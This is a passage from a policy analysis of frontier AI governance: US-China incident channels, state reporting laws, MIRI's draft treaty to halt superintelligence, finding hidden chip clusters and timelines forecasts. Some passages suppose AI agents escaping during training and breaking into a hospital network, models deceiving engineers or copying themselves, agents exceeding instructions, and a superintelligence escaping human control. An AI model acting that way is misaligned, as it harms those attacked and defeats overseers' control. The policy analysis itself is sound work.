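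The pledge resembles a statement from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander would like the AI dialogue to work the same way, with each government sharing its methods and acting in parallel, without bargaining over limits.

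On that model, a country that restricts itself first loses no bargaining power, because the countries aren't bargaining. But each country does only what it would have done anyway. This could lead to better testing in both countries, but it is unlikely to stop either from building a system that it believes it needs and the other fears.

### What an incident channel could transmit

A hotline is useful only if a government knows there has been an incident to report. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during training and breaks into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to computers in the United States and wonder whether an intelligence agency is behind it. A prompt message from the US government could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but several things have to go right before it can send one.

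The company has to notice what its agent did and then tell the government, but SB 53 might not require it to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Even if the law did, the company could take 15 days to report, and the report would go to California, which doesn't have to pass it on to the federal government. By then the Chinese government might have drawn its own conclusions about the break-in.

New York's shorter deadline will help once it applies, but that report also goes to a state agency. A federal duty to report would suit the channel better, particularly if it covered any unauthorised access to foreign computers and set a deadline in hours. Until Congress creates one, the federal government depends largely on what companies volunteer, what state officials pass on and what its own agencies detect. The Medicare breach is a discouraging precedent, since even Australia, an American ally,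 did not hear of it for months.

China may be better prepared for some incidents, because its network operators must report the more serious ones within hours. But that duty covers network attacks and failures, so it might not apply to a Chinese laboratory whose model deceived its engineers or copied itself without causing an outage.

The officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to mention, and the two governments have no shared threshold. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the governments also lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body to fill these gaps. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about incidents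 and domestic governance, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the regular talks that the American and Chinese militaries hold about encounters at sea.

Domestic reporting law could supply much of what such a body needs. If American and Chinese laws defined a loss-of-control incident in similar ways, officials wouldn't have to argue about the definition during an emergency. With reports from several companies, they would also be able to tell routine incidents from alarming ones.

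But a duty to report could make the channel less effective if companies expected their reports to reach Beijing. An incident report may describe an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards or in widely used software, which a rival's hackers could exploit. Companies worried about this might describe incidents vaguely or interpret the law narrowly. The government would therefore need to send abroad a much shorter warning than the report it requires from companies. For example, it would be enough at first to report that an American agent had accidentally entered a hospital network, when it did so, and which addresses it used.

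### Whether domestic rules led to the talks

There is no clear evidence that any domestic AI rule brought about the dialogue or the incident channel. The closest evidence is MacCarthy and Schonander's remark that Trump's June executive order gave his administration "something to bring to the table". But the order was voluntary for companies, and Trump signed it after he and Xi had agreed to talk.

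MacCarthy and Schonander identify a different turning point, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". By September, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for stricter regulation. These events explain the timing better than SB 53 does. The Geneva talks also took place before California, New York or Illinois passed a frontier law.

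The state laws might have had some unseen influence. Diplomats rarely publish their reasons, and officials who discuss incident reporting may well have read California's definition. Domestic institutions could also matter more once the talks turn to practical matters. If the two governments compare how they test models, the American side will presumably rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests Chinese models, and the Chinese side on bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

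The companies' behaviour only partly supports the idea that regulated firms will seek a treaty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that regulating the frontier would require cooperation between the United States and China. But he was worried about the pace of AI development, and a law that costs Anthropic perhaps 1% or 2% of its training budget gives it little reason to demand that Moonshot bear the same cost. The American CFC producers changed their minds when they faced much more expensive rules. A bill that could block releases, like the one senators have been drafting, would be a better test of whether AI companies do the same.

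## What international limits would add, and whether they pass the same test

An international agreement could restrain American and Chinese developers at the same time, which no domestic rule can do. But it would face problems similar to those critics find in domestic rules. Some countries might refuse to join, members might cheat, better methods might make small hidden projects dangerous, and negotiations might take too long. A strict agreement would probably still reduce risk more than domestic rules alone, provided the United States and China both joined and could find most of each other's hidden chips. Current laws provide little of what such an agreement would need.

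### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers could do so safely, which might take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They would be the first, and perhaps the only, members of its Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body would set standards, collect declarations and coordinate inspections. In an emergency its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

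The rules for training would depend on compute:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
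- Developers could keep running the models they already had, but couldn't give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

The ban would apply even to training runs much smaller than those behind today's frontier models. Training Kimi K3 probably took about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained within the limit more capable.

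To enforce these rules, governments would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. The cut-off is 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or other chips with the same total speed. At a realistic speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, they would reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check it. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

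The draft gives each country 120 days to find and move all these clusters. But its appendix allows two years to find those with fewer than 100 chips, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for them.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, reduces the computing power needed to train it, lets developers spread training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

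If a country suspected a hidden project, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no country has ever used the convention's short-notice inspections. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, which the draft permits and relies on.

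Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. They could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. That condition may be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

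### An agency to supervise national rules

A lighter design would leave most regulation to national governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Each country would develop its own rules on risk assessments, security, data centres and testing before release. The agency would turn these into common standards and monitor whether countries met them. It would start by checking published documents and might eventually inspect data centres.

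Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI under safeguards, whereas MIRI's agreement would halt it. The agency's main leverage would be a separate agreement whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

This design requires much less of governments and could grow out of existing testing institutes. But it could develop slowly, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. Belfield expected the members to be the United States and its allies, because hostility, espionage and the existing chip controls would probably keep China out. Such an agency would have the same gap as domestic rules, because it could supervise Anthropic and Mistral but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Its chip controls would add little to those the United States already has.

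Even if China joined, the limits might not cover every important model. Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and K3 was probably below it.

### What national law would have to supply

A treaty binds governments, which then need legal powers over companies and researchers. The table compares the powers each design would require with those in the Californian and European laws in force in December 2026.

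| National law would need | For MIRI's halt | For an international agency | Already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on training compute | From 10^22 operations | From about 10^26 | California from 10^26; EU from 10^25 |
| A register of large chip clusters | Yes, above 16 H100s | Reports on the largest data centres | No |
| Inspections | Continuous, with foreign inspectors | Audits, and perhaps foreign inspectors later | The EU can evaluate models; no routine data-centre inspections |
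| Approval before training | Yes, from 10^22 operations | Possibly later | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including for reports to the coalition | Useful | Yes, in California and the EU |
| Penalties for banned research | Yes, possibly prison | No | No |
| Safety plans and incident reports | Useful | Yes | Yes |

The agency could reasonably build on existing laws. It would need common standards for safety plans, tests and serious incidents, and regulators in California and Brussels are already gaining experience with all three.

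They are a much weaker foundation for MIRI's halt, because they regulate models and the halt depends on controlling chips. An official could not use California's safety plans to find the state's AI chips. MIRI's monitoring would also begin at a ten-thousandth of California's compute threshold, so it would cover many developers that no frontier regulator deals with today.

Existing laws overlap most with MIRI's proposed agreement on whistleblower protection. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people within their company. The EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. MIRI's agreement would have to go much further than either law, protecting an American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret data centre and offering asylum to a Chinese engineer who told American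 inspectors about one.

A treaty could come first and lead Congress to grant the missing powers. Congress passed the main law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, after the United States had joined, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol. Some of MIRI's measures might still raise constitutional problems in the United States. The government would probably have to compensate owners if it seized their chips, and a ban on research could conflict with free speech protections. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

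The most useful preparation for MIRI's agreement would be a national register of AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, outlines a gradual path in which the United States and China first track their own chips and research. They then set up secure communication channels, warn each other of major training runs and jointly test verification methods before accepting binding limits. The two governments have already agreed on an incident channel, but the frontier laws in force don't require anyone to count chips.

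### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and asked when enforcement would break down. They think governments could track new chips, because only a few factories make them, and could control chips in monitored facilities by cutting the power if necessary. Finding hidden chips is harder, and it becomes much harder as clusters get smaller.

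A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. One automated system for analysing these images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

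The next table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach different amounts of training, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

| Hidden chips | MIRI's limit (10^24) | About Kimi K3's level (10^25) | California's threshold (10^26) | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | Usually visible to satellites |
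| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | Fits in a container |

A cheater with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, perhaps without showing up in satellite images. But the cheater would need three years to reach 10^26 operations. The agreement would therefore be better at preventing secret projects as large as today's largest than at enforcing its own limit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that two other proposals would ban training only above 10^27 operations. Such a ban would be easier to enforce but would permit much more powerful models.

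A government that deliberately hid a data centre could conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further investigation. A single secret project is unlikely to have all of those, but it would need only a small fraction of them.

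Sales records and informants could supplement satellite detection. The records could show where chips went, and a large project would employ many people who might talk. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find secret projects, and suggests paying informants. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial wrongdoing.

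Checking chips that a country has declared is a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that rival governments could later check how the chips had been used, though it would not help with undeclared chips.

A ban on research would be even harder to verify. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, embedded auditors and automated reviews of code, but some aren't ready to use. About half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and MIRI's agreement would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. But researchers often need more chips to test whether an idea works at scale, which would give inspectors a better chance of catching them.

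### When training gets cheaper

MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train now, an equally capable one would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need only 1,000 in about two years, which would make it much harder to see from space.

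The thresholds in domestic laws become outdated at the same rate, but the problem is worse for a treaty meant to last decades, so MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as training. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the guess speculative. If 10% as much research produced 10% as much progress each year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take about 42 years instead of four. Progress isn't always steady, though. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

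AI systems that can do research make this harder. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. Claude now reportedly leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A secret project with a similar model would need fewer human researchers, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were working on as well as whether anyone was training them. MIRI's researchers concede that this could become very difficult or even impossible.

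Like domestic rules, international limits can't undo the release of an open-weight model. A treaty signed tomorrow would do little to stop a criminal from using K3 in a cyberattack, though it could prevent more capable successors.

### Countries outside the agreement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could succeed without every country joining if it controlled the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs. Three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips use. Countries outside the coalition would struggle to replace chips that wore out, and the coalition could monitor any chips they rented from its members. It could offer supervised computing power to countries that joined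 and ban imports of AI services from those that didn't. Members would also forbid their citizens from helping with banned research abroad.

This is a good answer to the worry about a country with few chips, but it depends heavily on both the United States and China taking part. If China stayed out, it would keep at least 10% of the world's AI computing power, its own chip industry and the developers closest behind the leading American ones, so an American-led halt would be little better than a unilateral one. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack the three leading developers, most of the chip designers and nearly three-quarters of the computing power.

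Limits in the United States and China alone wouldn't be enough. About 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is elsewhere. If the world's chips are spread in the same proportion, about 3.6 million are outside both countries. Training another K3 would need only about 10,000. The MIRI team accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips would have to join. It expects most of them to do so because they depend on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. That seems plausible, particularly where American companies own the data centres, but it would take time.

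MIRI's researchers also see limits to the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation. The world has lived with nuclear weapons in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but the researchers think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat, though this comparison holds only to the extent that leaders believe in the threat.

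If both powers joined, the agreement could pass the test better than domestic rules do. In the earlier example of two independent projects, perfect domestic rules still left the foreign project's 10% risk. A treaty that stopped both projects would do better as long as secret and non-member projects together carried a risk below 10%. That seems likely at first, because those projects would have fewer chips and researchers, but the treaty's advantage would shrink as training became cheaper.

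### Lost advantage and broken promises

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, oppose binding limits on American AI. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), they argue that rivals would cheat and then catch up with the United States or overtake it. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that this fear is reasonable.

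MIRI's researchers admit their agreement would give up the American lead, but they consider that better than even a 10% chance of human extinction. American companies could keep running their existing models, so they would still have better ones than their Chinese competitors when training stopped. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely will think the agreement isn't worth it, since a long halt would also sacrifice medical and economic progress. The disagreement is therefore as much about how dangerous AI is as about whether China would comply.

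McBride and Thierer accept that governments can monitor weapons such as nuclear bombs, partly because the components are scarce and hard to move, but they think AI is becoming too cheap to control in the same way. MIRI's researchers answer that advanced chips are still scarce and easy to track. The evidence on hidden data centres suggests that MIRI is mostly right about clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and that McBride and Thierer are right about much smaller ones.

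They also doubt that companies would give inspectors deep access to their models, data and code. MIRI's agreement would require an American company to show all its training code to a Chinese inspector. The inspector would work under supervision and couldn't take copies, but could still remember a valuable idea. Scher suggests using an AI system to review the code and report only whether it broke the rules. Both governments would then need assurance, which nobody can yet provide, that nobody had fooled the system or withheld code from it.

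### Who would control the enforcers

A system strong enough to stop secret AI projects could also be used for oppression. Scher warns that governments could misuse some verification methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could decide together which AI research was illegal in every member country. Other members could recommend amendments but couldn't vote on them unless they joined the council.

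The agreement would also let a member attack a project if it had credible evidence that the project was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

MIRI's researchers reply that the race towards superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unmatched power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow rules and transparency could limit abuse. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. If it is far off, people would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

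The veto also protects the United States and China from each other, but it doesn't protect a small country or a dissident researcher from both. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would make abuse harder, but a government with something to hide could refuse a judge or use the delay to move its chips.

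## Whether the replies work in the time available

Passing domestic rules, getting other countries to copy them and agreeing international limits all take time, and several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, the only rules likely to matter are those already in force or about to take effect. A treaty could come in time only if governments moved much faster than they did on CFCs, biological weapons or nuclear tests. A treaty becomes realistic if dangerous AI is ten years away.

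### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The detailed forecasts that expect advanced AI soonest come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025. One of its milestones is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that the first milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

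Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in a personal capacity that naively extrapolating recent progress leads to superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. METR's Thomas Kwa gave the latest date, using a simple model that put 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032 (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). Kwa published it in February, before most of the evidence that changed the others' forecasts.

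These forecasts aren't independent. Kwa adapted the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland and colleagues used one of Davidson's models, and Cotra thanked two members of the AI Futures Project for comments.

The forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Cotra underestimated progress. In January she guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative.

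### Whether progress has sped up

A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

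Cotra thinks that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be multiplying researchers' labour by far more than two. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff estimate about 12 times.

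The blogger nostalgebraist has a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have gained from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, but each company has sped up only once (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which fits this account. METR's team agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but its reasons for crediting AI with the current pace are redacted.

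On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls about as much in six months as it did from 2022 to the end of 2025.

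That doesn't mean dangerous AI will arrive seven times sooner. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, because much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Nobody knows what loss a superhuman researcher would have, so the line can't be extended to predict when one will arrive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

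Even if the curve is accurate, AI may not have caused the bend. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March as the combined result of two years of research. If that explains the bend, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the ideas it had accumulated, whereas it should continue or steepen if AI is driving it. Another year of data could distinguish the two explanations, but by the shortest forecasts that would be too late to be useful.

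It therefore seems reasonable to take the possibility of one year seriously, though it is not established, and to ask what could be done in three years or ten.

### How long laws and treaties take

The table measures each delay from dated events and compares it with the three windows.

| Step | Dates | Delay | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of a state frontier law to enactment | California, January to September 2025 | 9 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
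| Enactment to first copies | New York, March 2026; Illinois, July 2026 | 6 and 9 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic restriction to treaty signature | Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972 | 2.4 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Nuclear tests, 1992 to 1996 | 4 years | No | No | Yes |
| | CFCs, 1978 to 1987 | 9.5 years | No | No | Yes |
| Signature to entry into force | CFCs, 1987 to 1989 | 1.3 years | No | Yes | Yes |
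| | Biological weapons, 1972 to 1975 | Just under 3 years | No | Barely | Yes |
| | Nuclear tests, since 1996 | 30 years so far | No | No | No |

Added together, the treaty delays came to 5.3 years for biological weapons and 10.8 years for CFCs, measured from the first domestic restriction to a treaty in force. None of the three treaties was in force within three years of the first domestic restriction, and only the biological weapons treaty was in force within ten.

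California's nine months also understate how long the state took. Its legislators introduced SB 1047, which was later vetoed, in February 2024, so almost two years passed between the state's first frontier AI bill and a law in force.

With one year left, the reply that domestic rules cover most of the frontier still works, because the Californian and European laws already apply and New York's starts in January 2027. But these laws mostly require disclosure. Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until January 2028, by which time Lifland and colleagues think AI may well have surpassed top experts at nearly everything. Stronger coverage would have to come from measures a government can impose quickly, such as the US Commerce Department's June order against Fable and Mythos.

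Three years is long enough for governments to copy each other's AI laws, at least if they already want to regulate, though no government abroad has clearly copied SB 53 yet. Two governments could also sign a treaty in that time, but if it moved at the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention, it would not yet be in force. They might instead make a political agreement that needs no ratification, as the United States and China did with their incident channel.

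If ten years are available, international limits become the most promising reply and coverage becomes the least promising, because foreign developers have usually matched American models within months.

### Whether a crisis would speed things up

All these delays come from fairly calm periods, and governments can act much faster after a shock. The Patriot Act became law within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took until September to adopt a convention requiring early notification of such accidents, and it entered into force in October. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty was in force by October 1963, less than a year after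 the crisis.

These are counterexamples to the table, but in both nuclear cases much of the work had been done beforehand. The three powers had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the IAEA had issued guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The agreements were also narrow. Under the 1986 convention, governments agreed to provide information, and the 1963 treaty banned tests detectable from abroad but allowed underground ones. When states had more to settle, they moved slowly even after a disaster. They adopted the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared COVID-19 an emergency.

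The only fast agreement on AI so far has been with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They signed it four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, though the timing doesn't prove that the disclosure prompted the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

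A worse incident might quickly turn the incident channel between the United States and China into a binding duty to notify. It would do less to speed up MIRI's proposed halt, because even frightened governments would still have to find hidden chips.

There may also be too little time to respond between the warning and the catastrophe. For a crisis to help, the warning must come early enough for people to recognise it and for governments to act. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report suggests how long recognition could take. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.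 If governments then needed the six months they took after Chernobyl, the warning would have to come about ten months ahead. If the pace of AI progress doubled, a ten-month warning would shrink to five months.

How serious this is depends on the route to catastrophe. After a biological attack that killed thousands of people, governments could still respond before a worse one. A near-war could frighten two leaders into an agreement, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, governments might not get a second chance, so waiting for a shock is a poor plan for that risk.

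### Weak limits now or stronger ones later

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies file emergency plans in advance with a public registry. The plans would explain how each would respond to particular emergencies and what would trigger the response. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Seeing one another's plans would reduce doubt about what everyone else will do, though it wouldn't show how much is needed. Mengesha argues that such arrangements should be compared with having no coordination, since a perfect system isn't available.

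Pachocki's proposal is more restrictive. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but listed drawbacks. Lorica describes two of them. The limits would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the wait to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit rose.

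Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap on loss could therefore roughly halve the pace of capability gains at best, if the result also holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

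Suppose American laboratories are a year from a dangerous system, Chinese ones are six months behind, and the cap halves the American pace. The American laboratories would now need two years. If the Chinese ones continued at full speed, they would build such a system in 18 months, so the world would gain six months. If they accepted the same cap, it would gain a year. Six months is about how long New York took to copy California. That time would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate, but otherwise the United States would have given up its lead for a short delay.

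So the case for imperfect coordination now is strongest when the limits are easy to tighten and preserve most of the lead. Lifland and colleagues want something stricter, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That order makes sense if their forecast is right, because companies could stop within days while governments negotiated. If advanced AI is ten years away, an early pause would waste time that governments could spend negotiating a better agreement.

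### Competition for political effort

People who want international limits sometimes worry that domestic campaigns use up the money, staff and attention that a treaty needs. Effort is limited. Last summer the AI Futures Project published both an international plan and a proposal for American regulation, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists that work as one reason the project's forecasts were late. But the two publications also show that the same few people could work on both.

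Much of the effort spent on domestic AI rules couldn't be redirected to international limits. A New York state legislator can't negotiate with China, and would probably have spent the time on housing or schools if not on the state's AI law. The conflict is more serious in Congress and in small advocacy groups, where the same people could work on either. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and senators who have just fought over a domestic bill may be reluctant to fight over a treaty too.

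The earlier example of two independent projects gives a rough way to compare a domestic law with a treaty. Halving the risk at home cut the total from 19% to 14.5%. A treaty that left a total risk of 5% would cut it by 14 points, about three times as much. If the treaty had only a one-in-three chance of entering into force before the danger arrived, its expected reduction in risk would be about the same as the domestic law's. Campaigners should then work on whichever is easier to pass. The less time there is, the stronger the case for the domestic law, though a law that only requires reports would cut the risk at home by much less than half.

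This comparison assumes that passing one measure doesn't change the chances of the other, which is the point in dispute. The coming year offers a modest test, because New York and Illinois will join California with frontier laws in force, while most other states have none. If voters and members of Congress from the states with laws become less interested in an agreement with China than those from similar states without them, domestic rules are probably reducing the political pressure needed for a treaty. If the sponsors of the state laws go on to campaign for international limits, as five of them began to do in September, work on domestic laws is leading to work on international ones. Records of how advocacy groups divide their staff and money would be better evidence, especially if they covered the months before and after a domestic law passed.
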